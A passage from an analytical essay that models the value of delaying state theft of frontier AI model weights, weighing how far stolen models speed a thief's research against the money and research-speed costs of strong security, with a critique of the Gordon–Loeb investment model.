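| 1 June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

Each month of delay, early or late, prevents 0.2 months of permanent catching up. The first month is still the most valuable, but by a smaller margin than before. The choice of one year is arbitrary. If the gain really is permanent, it exceeds the 18 point-months from direct use after about 19 months.

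The head start would probably not be entirely permanent, though. The formula assumes that the thief's pace depends only on how far its research has got, but new chips arrive on fixed dates. If the thief's stock of chips doubles every nine months, a thief who reaches each stage 0.8 months early has about 6 per cent fewer chips at that stage, so part of the head start would wear off. The gain would also be smaller if about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, as in Gan's catch-up model, because a better research assistant might not speed up diffusion.

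### Faster than what?

The multiplier m must be the stolen model's speedup relative to whatever the thief could have used anyway. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine in *AI 2027* that China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the pace at which its developer improves its algorithms. They estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing for the other half. Tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement therefore only doubles the overall pace of progress, so 3 would be the wrong value for m.

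The thief's own models also help with its research. If they already make its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, its overall progress is 25 per cent faster. Stealing Agent-2 would then raise its pace from 1.25 to 2, so m is 1.6. The theft would cut the thief's lag by 1.5 months, compared with 2.7 months if m were 3.

A thief may also be able to rent the model it wants to steal. Suppose the developer in the standard example released its January model on 1 May, and the thief's researchers could then use it through ordinary or fake accounts. The stolen copy would give them only two months of extra help, in March and April. With m at 1.25, the theft would shorten the lag by 0.4 months instead of 0.8. If the developer had released the model on 1 March, the theft would add almost nothing to the thief's research, although the thief would no longer have to worry about the developer watching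 or closing its accounts. This is why Banerjee's argument concerns unreleased models.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and said that Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

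According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work done by AI. The index also measures the share of the work that Claude leads, while m depends on how fast the work gets done, and the two can differ a lot. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. If writing code takes up a third of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.33 times as fast.

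*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported being about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. The fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The same calculation for the other survey gives 2 to 4 per cent.

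These rates give a rough idea of m in the standard example. When the copy starts working, it is 7.2 points better than the thief's own model, and after the thief's next step it is 3.6 points better.

| Reported gain in productivity | Gain per ECI point | m at first | m after the thief's next step | Cut in the thief's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 per cent | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.4 months |
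| 2 times | 4 per cent | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.7 months |
| 4 times | 9 per cent | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.3 months |

The simple formula's estimate of 0.8 months falls within this range. The lower half of the table seems too generous, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because a faster worker doesn't speed up the experiments the work depends on.

A follower might benefit more than these figures suggest, since much of its work is repeating what the leader has already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one test, and that fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. However, the test supplies each paper's code and data, which a follower would not have for the leader's secret research.

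If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, we might expect the frontier to be moving faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds limited evidence that it is. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. This is a reason to doubt the largest multipliers, although AI may still be contributing, because progress might have slowed without it.

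Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing, each extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. At 9 per cent, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, so a thief's head start would not grow by itself. If the rate were above 15 per cent, the head start could grow by itself, and the permanent gain in the formula would be too low. They describe the calculation as very rough and think the true rate has been rising.

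### Research also needs chips

A stolen model can suggest experiments and write their code, but the thief still needs chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

AI research assistants also need chips. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Suppose a stolen model would make the thief's research 1.5 times as fast, but running it takes up a fifth of the chips the thief uses for experiments. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, losing those chips slows the research by 11 per cent, and m falls from 1.5 to 1.34.

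A thief that is short of chips may also have to choose between research and other uses. It can't gain both the 18 point-months from direct use and the 11.5 from faster research if it needs the same chips for both. To get around this, the thief could distill the stolen model into a smaller one that needs less compute, as The Cipher Brief suggests. The smaller model would probably be worse at research, but it would leave more chips for experiments.

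### Could one theft put the thief in front?

With Banerjee's fivefold model, the answer depends heavily on the developer's pace. The developer has the same model and has had it for longer, so it could also speed up. If only the thief sped up, an m of 5 would cut its lag by 3.2 months, to 2.8.

Suppose the developer and the thief both work at an ordinary pace until 1 January, when the developer finishes the model and starts to work five times as fast. The thief has a stolen copy running from 1 March and speeds up by the same factor. The thief still needs four months' worth of ordinary research to match the model, and now does it in 24 days, finishing around 25 March. By then the developer has done another 14 months' worth of ordinary research. Without the theft, the thief would have matched the model on 1 July, and the developer would by then have been 30 months' worth of ordinary research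 ahead.

The theft therefore saves the thief 16 months of ordinary progress, or 19.2 points, but doesn't put it ahead of the developer. To overtake the developer, the thief would need another advantage, such as more chips or a pause by the developer. The thief would easily pass any third country without such a model.

Delay is very valuable in this case. If the copy started working a month later, the thief would end up 18 months' worth of research behind instead of 14, a difference of 4.8 points in every later month. In the example where m is 1.25, a month of delay makes a lasting difference of only 0.24 points.

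*AI 2027* describes such a theft in more detail. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. By August, DeepCent has trained the copy further and is two months behind.

Cutting the lag from six months to two is the most the formula allows in the standard example, because even an enormous m can't shorten it by more than M − L, or four months. DeepCent does it differently, by using the copy as the starting point for its own next model, so it doesn't have to repeat the research that led to Agent-2. If a thief did this and then stayed two months behind, a single theft would be worth 57.6 point-months a year, as much as stealing every generation.

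It would be difficult for DeepCent to stay only two months behind. In August it is moving only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has too few chips. If the developer's pace were constant, a follower moving half as fast would go from two months behind back to six months behind within eight months. In the story, DeepCent is still two months behind in October.

After the theft, China is closer to the frontier in time than it was before, but its models are further behind in capability. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lag at that pace amounts to about nine months of progress without AI. Between June and August 2027, the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lag amounts to at least twenty months of progress without AI.

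Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose these numbers for a scenario, and they warn that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, so the scenario is more useful as a check on the formula than as evidence. It works as a check because it includes the thief's shortage of chips and the developer's own acceleration.

### Stealing the methods instead

Stolen research methods, unlike stolen weights, can improve every model the thief trains until better methods replace them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computing power, but that some developers need up to 61 times as much of it as others to reach the same capability. Methods may therefore matter most to a thief who is short of chips.

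Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 ECI points. Suppose a thief steals a method that halves the computing needed for training, and would otherwise have learned it a year later. If the thief needs three months to train its first model with the method, its models are 4.5 points better for the remaining nine months. That is worth about 40 point-months, more than twice as much as using the stolen January model directly. Such a method would be exceptional, since Cunningham and colleagues assume that a whole year of improvements only triples efficiency, but a thief with an informant could steal many smaller improvements.

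Each month of delay in the theft of the method would save 4.5 point-months, and the saving would hardly shrink until the thief was about to learn the method anyway. But methods take up kilobytes rather than terabytes, so a limit on outgoing traffic that delays the theft of weights by months would hardly delay the theft of methods. Employees can also remember methods and take them to a new job, and Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important ones.

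A thief can use stolen methods only if it has researchers who understand them and enough chips to train a model. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American companies' algorithmic secrets, but these aren't very useful to Russia because it has no major AI project. Russia could at least run a stolen model on whatever chips it had.

Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods already. If so, the thief's own lag is shorter and the weights add less. For example, if stolen methods had cut the lag from six months to four, direct use of the January model would be worth 7.2 point-months instead of 18. As with distillation, a developer that stopped its methods from leaking would give the thief more reason to steal the weights.

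## Setting the value of delay against its cost

A developer should keep adding months of delay as long as the next month is worth more than it costs. It has to compare month by month because a set of measures can be worth its total cost even when the last part isn't worth its own. In the standard example, if a thief has an even chance of stealing each generation, an extra month of delay on every generation adds 10.8 point-months a year to the developer's lead, and a second month adds 7.2. If the first month costs the equivalent of 4 point-months a year and the second costs 9, the developer should add only the first, for a net gain of 6.8 point-months a year. Adding both would gain 18 and cost 13, for a net gain of 5.

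Strong security takes money and can also slow the developer's research, so its full burden is harder to estimate than this example suggests. The money is easier to count, but slower research may matter more to a company racing its competitors.

### What strong security costs in money

In 2024, RAND considered level 5, the standard for resisting the strongest states, impossible to achieve. By August 2026, according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology was enough to build a level 5 facility for running finished models. Such a facility would have one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects rather than general use. IFP cites RAND's estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million.

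RAND researchers are highly confident that their design would protect a model for five years. Spread over those years, the cost of the larger version is $55 million to $69 million a year. If it delayed every theft by a month, and the thief would otherwise steal every generation on schedule, the developer would gain 14.4 point-months a year for about $4 million to $5 million each.

That price assumes that the facility holds the only copies of the weights. RAND warns that even comprehensive security fails if less secure copies exist elsewhere, and a developer would still need copies for training and research. A thief will probably take the quickest route. If stealing over the network takes one month and stealing through an insider takes two, a measure that adds three months to the network route delays the theft by only one month.

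Protecting a developer's whole operation would cost far more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. At an assumed $20 billion over five years, the same month of delay would cost about $280 million per point-month. But much of that money would buy chips, buildings and power that the developer needed anyway, so the comparison should include only the extra cost of securing them.

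Some security features also use up computing power. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that they keep 98 per cent of their normal performance with confidential computing, which protects data and weights while the chip is using them. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for running models on such hardware, added a single-digit percentage overhead to the hardware's own in a test with a small Llama 3 model. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 billion a year, so losing 2 per cent of its output would waste $170 million a year.

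Construction delays can cost more than that. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. If the loss is proportional to size and time, each month of delay for security work at a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $400 million. This favours planning security early. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the outset than to add later, and that sometimes they cannot be added later at all.

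### What it costs in research speed

The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report mostly agreed about basic security but disagreed much more about the strongest measures, especially those likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless authorised access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing traffic. Some expected these to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others expected them to severely harm legitimate use without preventing theft.

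*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' views on protecting research methods. The experts generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption in a given company. At the highest level of security, that disruption could include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Protecting methods interferes with daily work more than protecting model weights does, so a developer that wants only to delay weight theft would probably face a smaller slowdown.

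In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme separation of information typical of American government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also thought government security clearances were too slow for the industry. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

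The task force's draft standard shows where some of the lost speed would come from. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose keeping the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. To reduce the disruption, they would let AI models run research experiments outside the enclaves, on a wider network with no internet connection.

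Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this doesn't mean either company endorses it. By 2025, the companies had promised much weaker security. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

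There is no agreed figure for how much level 4 or 5 would slow research. For example, if a fifth of a developer's research needs direct access to the weights, and new restrictions make that part take 50 per cent longer, the research as a whole takes 10 per cent longer and the developer's pace falls by about 9 per cent.

Lost computing power has a smaller effect. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a 2 per cent loss slows research by about 1 per cent. Even an 11 per cent loss, roughly what the figures from NVIDIA and *OpenPcc* could add up to, would slow it by less than 6 per cent. Both figures come from running models rather than training them, so the loss in a large training run could be quite different.

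### How much slowdown is too much

In the standard example, the developer gains 1.2 points every month. If security slows it by a share s, it is 1.2 × s points below its old path after one month, 2.4 × s after two, and so on. Over h months, the loss adds up to

½ × 1.2 × s × h² point-months,

which is 86.4 × s in one year and 345.6 × s in two. The developer loses this much ground to rivals who don't steal from it, assuming they keep up their own pace.

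A measure that delays every theft by a month gains 14.4 point-months a year against a thief who steals every generation. This gain grows in proportion to time, but the loss from a permanent slowdown grows with the square of time, so the largest worthwhile slowdown shrinks as the period lengthens. The measure is worthwhile over one year if the slowdown is less than about 17 per cent, over two years if it is less than about 8 per cent, and over five years if it is less than about 3 per cent.

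So the choice of horizon can reverse the decision. If the thief steals half of all generations, a month of delay gains 10.8 point-months over one year and 21.6 over two. The 9 per cent slowdown in the example above would lose 7.9 point-months over one year and 31.4 over two, which makes the measure worthwhile over one year but not over two.

A thief who advances only by stealing can move no faster than the developer, so a slowdown affects the thief as well. If the developer works at full pace and the thief lags by two months, the thief trails by an average of 2.4 points. If an extra month of delay raises the lag to three months and the developer slows by a fraction s, the thief trails by an average of 1.2 × (1 − s) × 3 points, which is more than 2.4 as long as s is below one third.

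The developer's lead over the thief still grows less than it would at full pace, because the developer gains fewer points in three months of slower progress. Counting this loss too lowers the break-even slowdown from 17 to about 12 per cent over one year, and from 8 to about 7 per cent over two years.

The limit of one third also fails if the thief has a good research programme of its own. Suppose the thief starts 7.2 points behind on its own research and keeps gaining 1.2 points a month, while the developer slows to 0.8. After a year, the thief is 2.4 points behind without stealing anything, which is as close as theft would have brought it. Six months later it has caught up.

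### Slowing down once, or later

A one-time setback is much less harmful than a permanent loss of pace. If installing a measure sets the developer back by one month of progress and has no further effect, the developer stays 1.2 points below its old path. Against a thief who steals every generation, an extra month of delay adds 1.2 points to the developer's lead, which offsets the setback over any time horizon. A developer may therefore do well to accept some disruption now, such as rebuilding its software around narrow and secure ways of using the weights, if that avoids restricting its researchers for years.

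The timing of a slowdown matters too. A developer with a two-year horizon might be able to apply a strict measure for only one of those years. In either year, a month of delay gains 14.4 point-months against the thief who steals everything. But ground lost in the first year stays lost in the second, so slowing down in the first year loses 259.2 × s point-months, compared with 86.4 × s in the second. The break-even slowdown is therefore about 6 per cent in the first year and 17 per cent in the second. The difference would be smaller if the developer could make up some of the lost ground, and larger if the stakes were rising.

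This supports preparing strong security before applying it. Nevo recommends that the United States develop the tools for level 5, but not necessarily deploy them all immediately, and argues that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. In the standard example, the developer finishes two generations in that time, so it would have to decide well before it has the model it most wants to protect. Facilities and specialised hardware can take years to prepare, which is why Thiergart and colleagues focus on them in their first draft.

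### When a company's interest differs from everyone else's

The break-even slowdown is calculated as if whoever slows down to gain the delay receives its whole benefit. Nevo argues that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system. If a company counted a quarter of the benefit of delay but all of the loss from falling behind its rivals, it would accept a slowdown of only about 4 per cent over one year, instead of 17.

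A company that tightens security alone loses ground to rivals that don't. If all American companies adopted the same measure and slowed equally, they wouldn't lose ground to each other, but they would to foreign companies that relied on their own research. A common requirement could therefore make it worthwhile to delay theft longer than any single company would choose to. Nevo also concludes that market forces won't produce enough security without government help.

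### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the standard example with a 50 per cent chance that the thief steals each generation, and changes one input at a time. The step size changes with the generation spacing, so the developer's pace stays at 1.2 points a month. The last column gives the slowdown that would cancel the gain over one year, counting only the ground lost to rivals who don't steal.

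| Input changed | Added to the average gap per month of extra delay (points) | Break-even slowdown over one year |
|---|---|---|
| None (M = 6 months, A = 1 month, T = 3 months, p = 50 per cent) | 0.90 | 12.5 per cent |
| Own lag (M) of 4 months | 0.60 | 8.3 per cent |
| Own lag of 7 months | 0.90 | 12.5 per cent |
| Absorption time (A) of 4 months | 0.60 | 8.3 per cent |
| Generation spacing (T) of 1.5 months | 1.05 | 14.6 per cent |
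| Generation spacing of 6 months | 0.60 | 8.3 per cent |
| Recurrence probability (p) of 10 per cent | 0.23 | 3.2 per cent |
| Recurrence probability of 100 per cent | 1.20 | 16.7 per cent |

The recurrence probability, p, has the largest effect on the value of delay. Raising it from 10 to 100 per cent changes that value fivefold, while none of the other inputs changes it by a factor of two. As with Commey's rankings, this depends partly on the ranges chosen, but nobody has good grounds for a narrower range of p.

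Changing the own lag, M, affects the result only if M crosses one of the thief's possible waits, which are two and five months here, so lags of six and seven months give the same result. A developer that doesn't know M exactly should average over its possible values. If M is equally likely to be anywhere from three to eight months, a small extra delay adds about 0.78 points per month.

The effects of several inputs also depend on the values of others. The value of delay falls to 0.60 if the thief's own lag is short or its absorption time is long. If both are true, it falls to zero, because the thief would match the model on its own before it could use a stolen copy. If the thief steals every generation, the value is 1.20 for every lag, absorption time and spacing in the table, so these inputs matter most when theft is uncertain.

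Generation spacing and the chance of theft are hard to separate. The table keeps p at 50 per cent per generation, so the thief succeeds more often each year when generations come faster. If the thief's chance of success per month stayed the same instead, p would be about 29 per cent with a spacing of 1.5 months and 75 per cent with a spacing of six. The value of delay would then be 0.78 points at the shorter spacing and 0.90 points at the longer one. The table alone is therefore probably not enough to conclude that faster releases make delay more valuable.

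The break-even slowdown doesn't depend on the developer's pace. A developer that improves by 1.0 point a month instead of 1.2 gains less from delay and loses less from slowing down, in the same proportion. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on how well the Epoch index measures capability. The pace still matters when the cost is in dollars.

Developers know their own generation spacing, and outsiders can estimate it from release dates. Published comparisons of models give a rough range for M. Chip supplies and past experience suggest some limits for A. The chance of theft, p, is the most important input and the hardest to measure. IFP says that AI companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced state attackers from taking their weights, which suggests a high p for any such state that tries, but IFP doesn't give a number.

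Testing could help to estimate p. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military teams attack important AI systems as a foreign state would. But if the attackers succeeded in five out of ten exercises, the 95 per cent range for p would still run from about 19 to 81 per cent, and the value of delay from 0.4 to 1.2 points. Ten quarterly exercises would also take two and a half years, during which attackers and defences would change. Exercises are probably more useful for finding the quickest route to the weights than for estimating p precisely.

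### Delays that may not last as long as planned

A developer can't be sure how much delay a security measure will provide. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a transfer expected to take months might take days.

The value of an uncertain delay is the average of what each possible length would be worth, weighted by its probability. Suppose a developer expects a measure to delay every theft by four months, but thinks there is a good chance that the delay will be much shorter. The thief again steals half of all generations.

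| Delay the measure really adds | Chance | Added to the average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as planned | 30 per cent | 2.7 |
| 1 month | 30 per cent | 0.9 |
| None | 40 per cent | 0 |

On average, the measure adds 1.08 points, or 40 per cent of what the developer would expect if it trusted the plan. Over one year, this justifies a slowdown of up to 15 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent if the full four months were certain, so a developer that used the planned figure could easily accept too large a slowdown.

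The delay averages 1.5 months. A guaranteed delay of that length would add 1.2 points, slightly better than the uncertain delay, though uneven stakes could reverse this. The calculation shouldn't credit any delay beyond four months, when the thief's lag reaches M.

A developer may want to test an uncertain measure before adopting it. Suppose a measure has an even chance of adding one month of delay, worth 10.8 point-months a year, and an even chance of adding nothing. It would slow research by 7 per cent, a loss of about 6 point-months in the first year. The expected benefit is only 5.4 point-months, so the developer should turn it down. But if a test could show whether the measure works, the developer would adopt it only if it did, for an average net gain of 2.4 point-months. The test is therefore worth up to that amount.

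Using several measures with different weaknesses also helps. Suppose two measures each have an even chance of adding a month of delay. If both depend on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together, and there is a 50 per cent chance of no extra delay. If they are independent, that chance falls to 25 per cent, and the average addition to the gap rises from 0.75 points to about 0.83. RAND's benchmarks require four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5.

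### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known economic model of security spending. In the model, an organisation loses a fixed amount of money if an attacker breaches the security of its information. Spending more on security lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The organisation should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

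Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount to spend on security for two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach. In both, it is never more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. For example, an organisation with a 50 per cent chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $5 million and should spend at most about $1.8 million.

The bound holds as long as each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining expected loss than the dollar before. To see why, let E be the expected loss without any spending, z the best amount to spend, and R the expected loss that remains. The last dollar spent removes one dollar of loss, which is a share 1/R of what is left. If every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, then

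R ≤ E × e^(−z/R), and therefore z ≤ R × ln(E/R).

The right-hand side is largest when R is E/e, and it then equals E/e. So z can't be larger than that.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, an organisation loses the same amount whenever a breach happens, so spending on security helps only by making a breach less likely. The loss from the theft of a frontier AI model depends on when it happens. If the thief is certain to succeed eventually, a measure that only delays the theft would be worthless under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, but delaying a single theft by one month in the standard example saves 7.2 of the 18 point-months at stake.

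The 37 per cent bound can then fail. The first month of delay removes 40 per cent of the loss from that theft, the second a third of what remains, the third half, and the fourth all of it. The shares rise towards the end because the thief's own research makes the copy worthless on a fixed date. If each month of delay costs 3.5 point-months, the developer should delay the theft by all four months, because each saves at least 3.6. The total cost is 14 point-months, to prevent a loss of 18. That cost is 78 per cent of the loss, more than twice the bound.

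The bound still fails if progress is smooth rather than in steps. The theft causes a loss of 9.6 point-months, and each extra month of delay prevents less of that loss than the one before. If each month of delay means giving up 2.4 point-months, the developer should delay the theft by two months, giving up 4.8 point-months, or half of the loss.

The limit of 37 per cent of the loss applies again if the thief's other routes succeed at random times, as in Commey's model, and each month of protection costs the same. Each month without a theft then removes the same share of the remaining loss, about 15 per cent if the other routes succeed at a rate of 2 a year, and the developer should never spend more than the limit. How much of the loss is worth preventing therefore depends on whether the thief will catch up on a predictable date or at a random time.

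Gordon and Loeb also found that, in one of their two families of curves, an organisation should spend nothing on information that is almost certain to be breached, because spending barely lowers the chance of a breach. This may be good advice about preventing theft by the strongest states, but it is wrong about delaying it, because delay is worth most to a developer that expects every generation of its models to be stolen.
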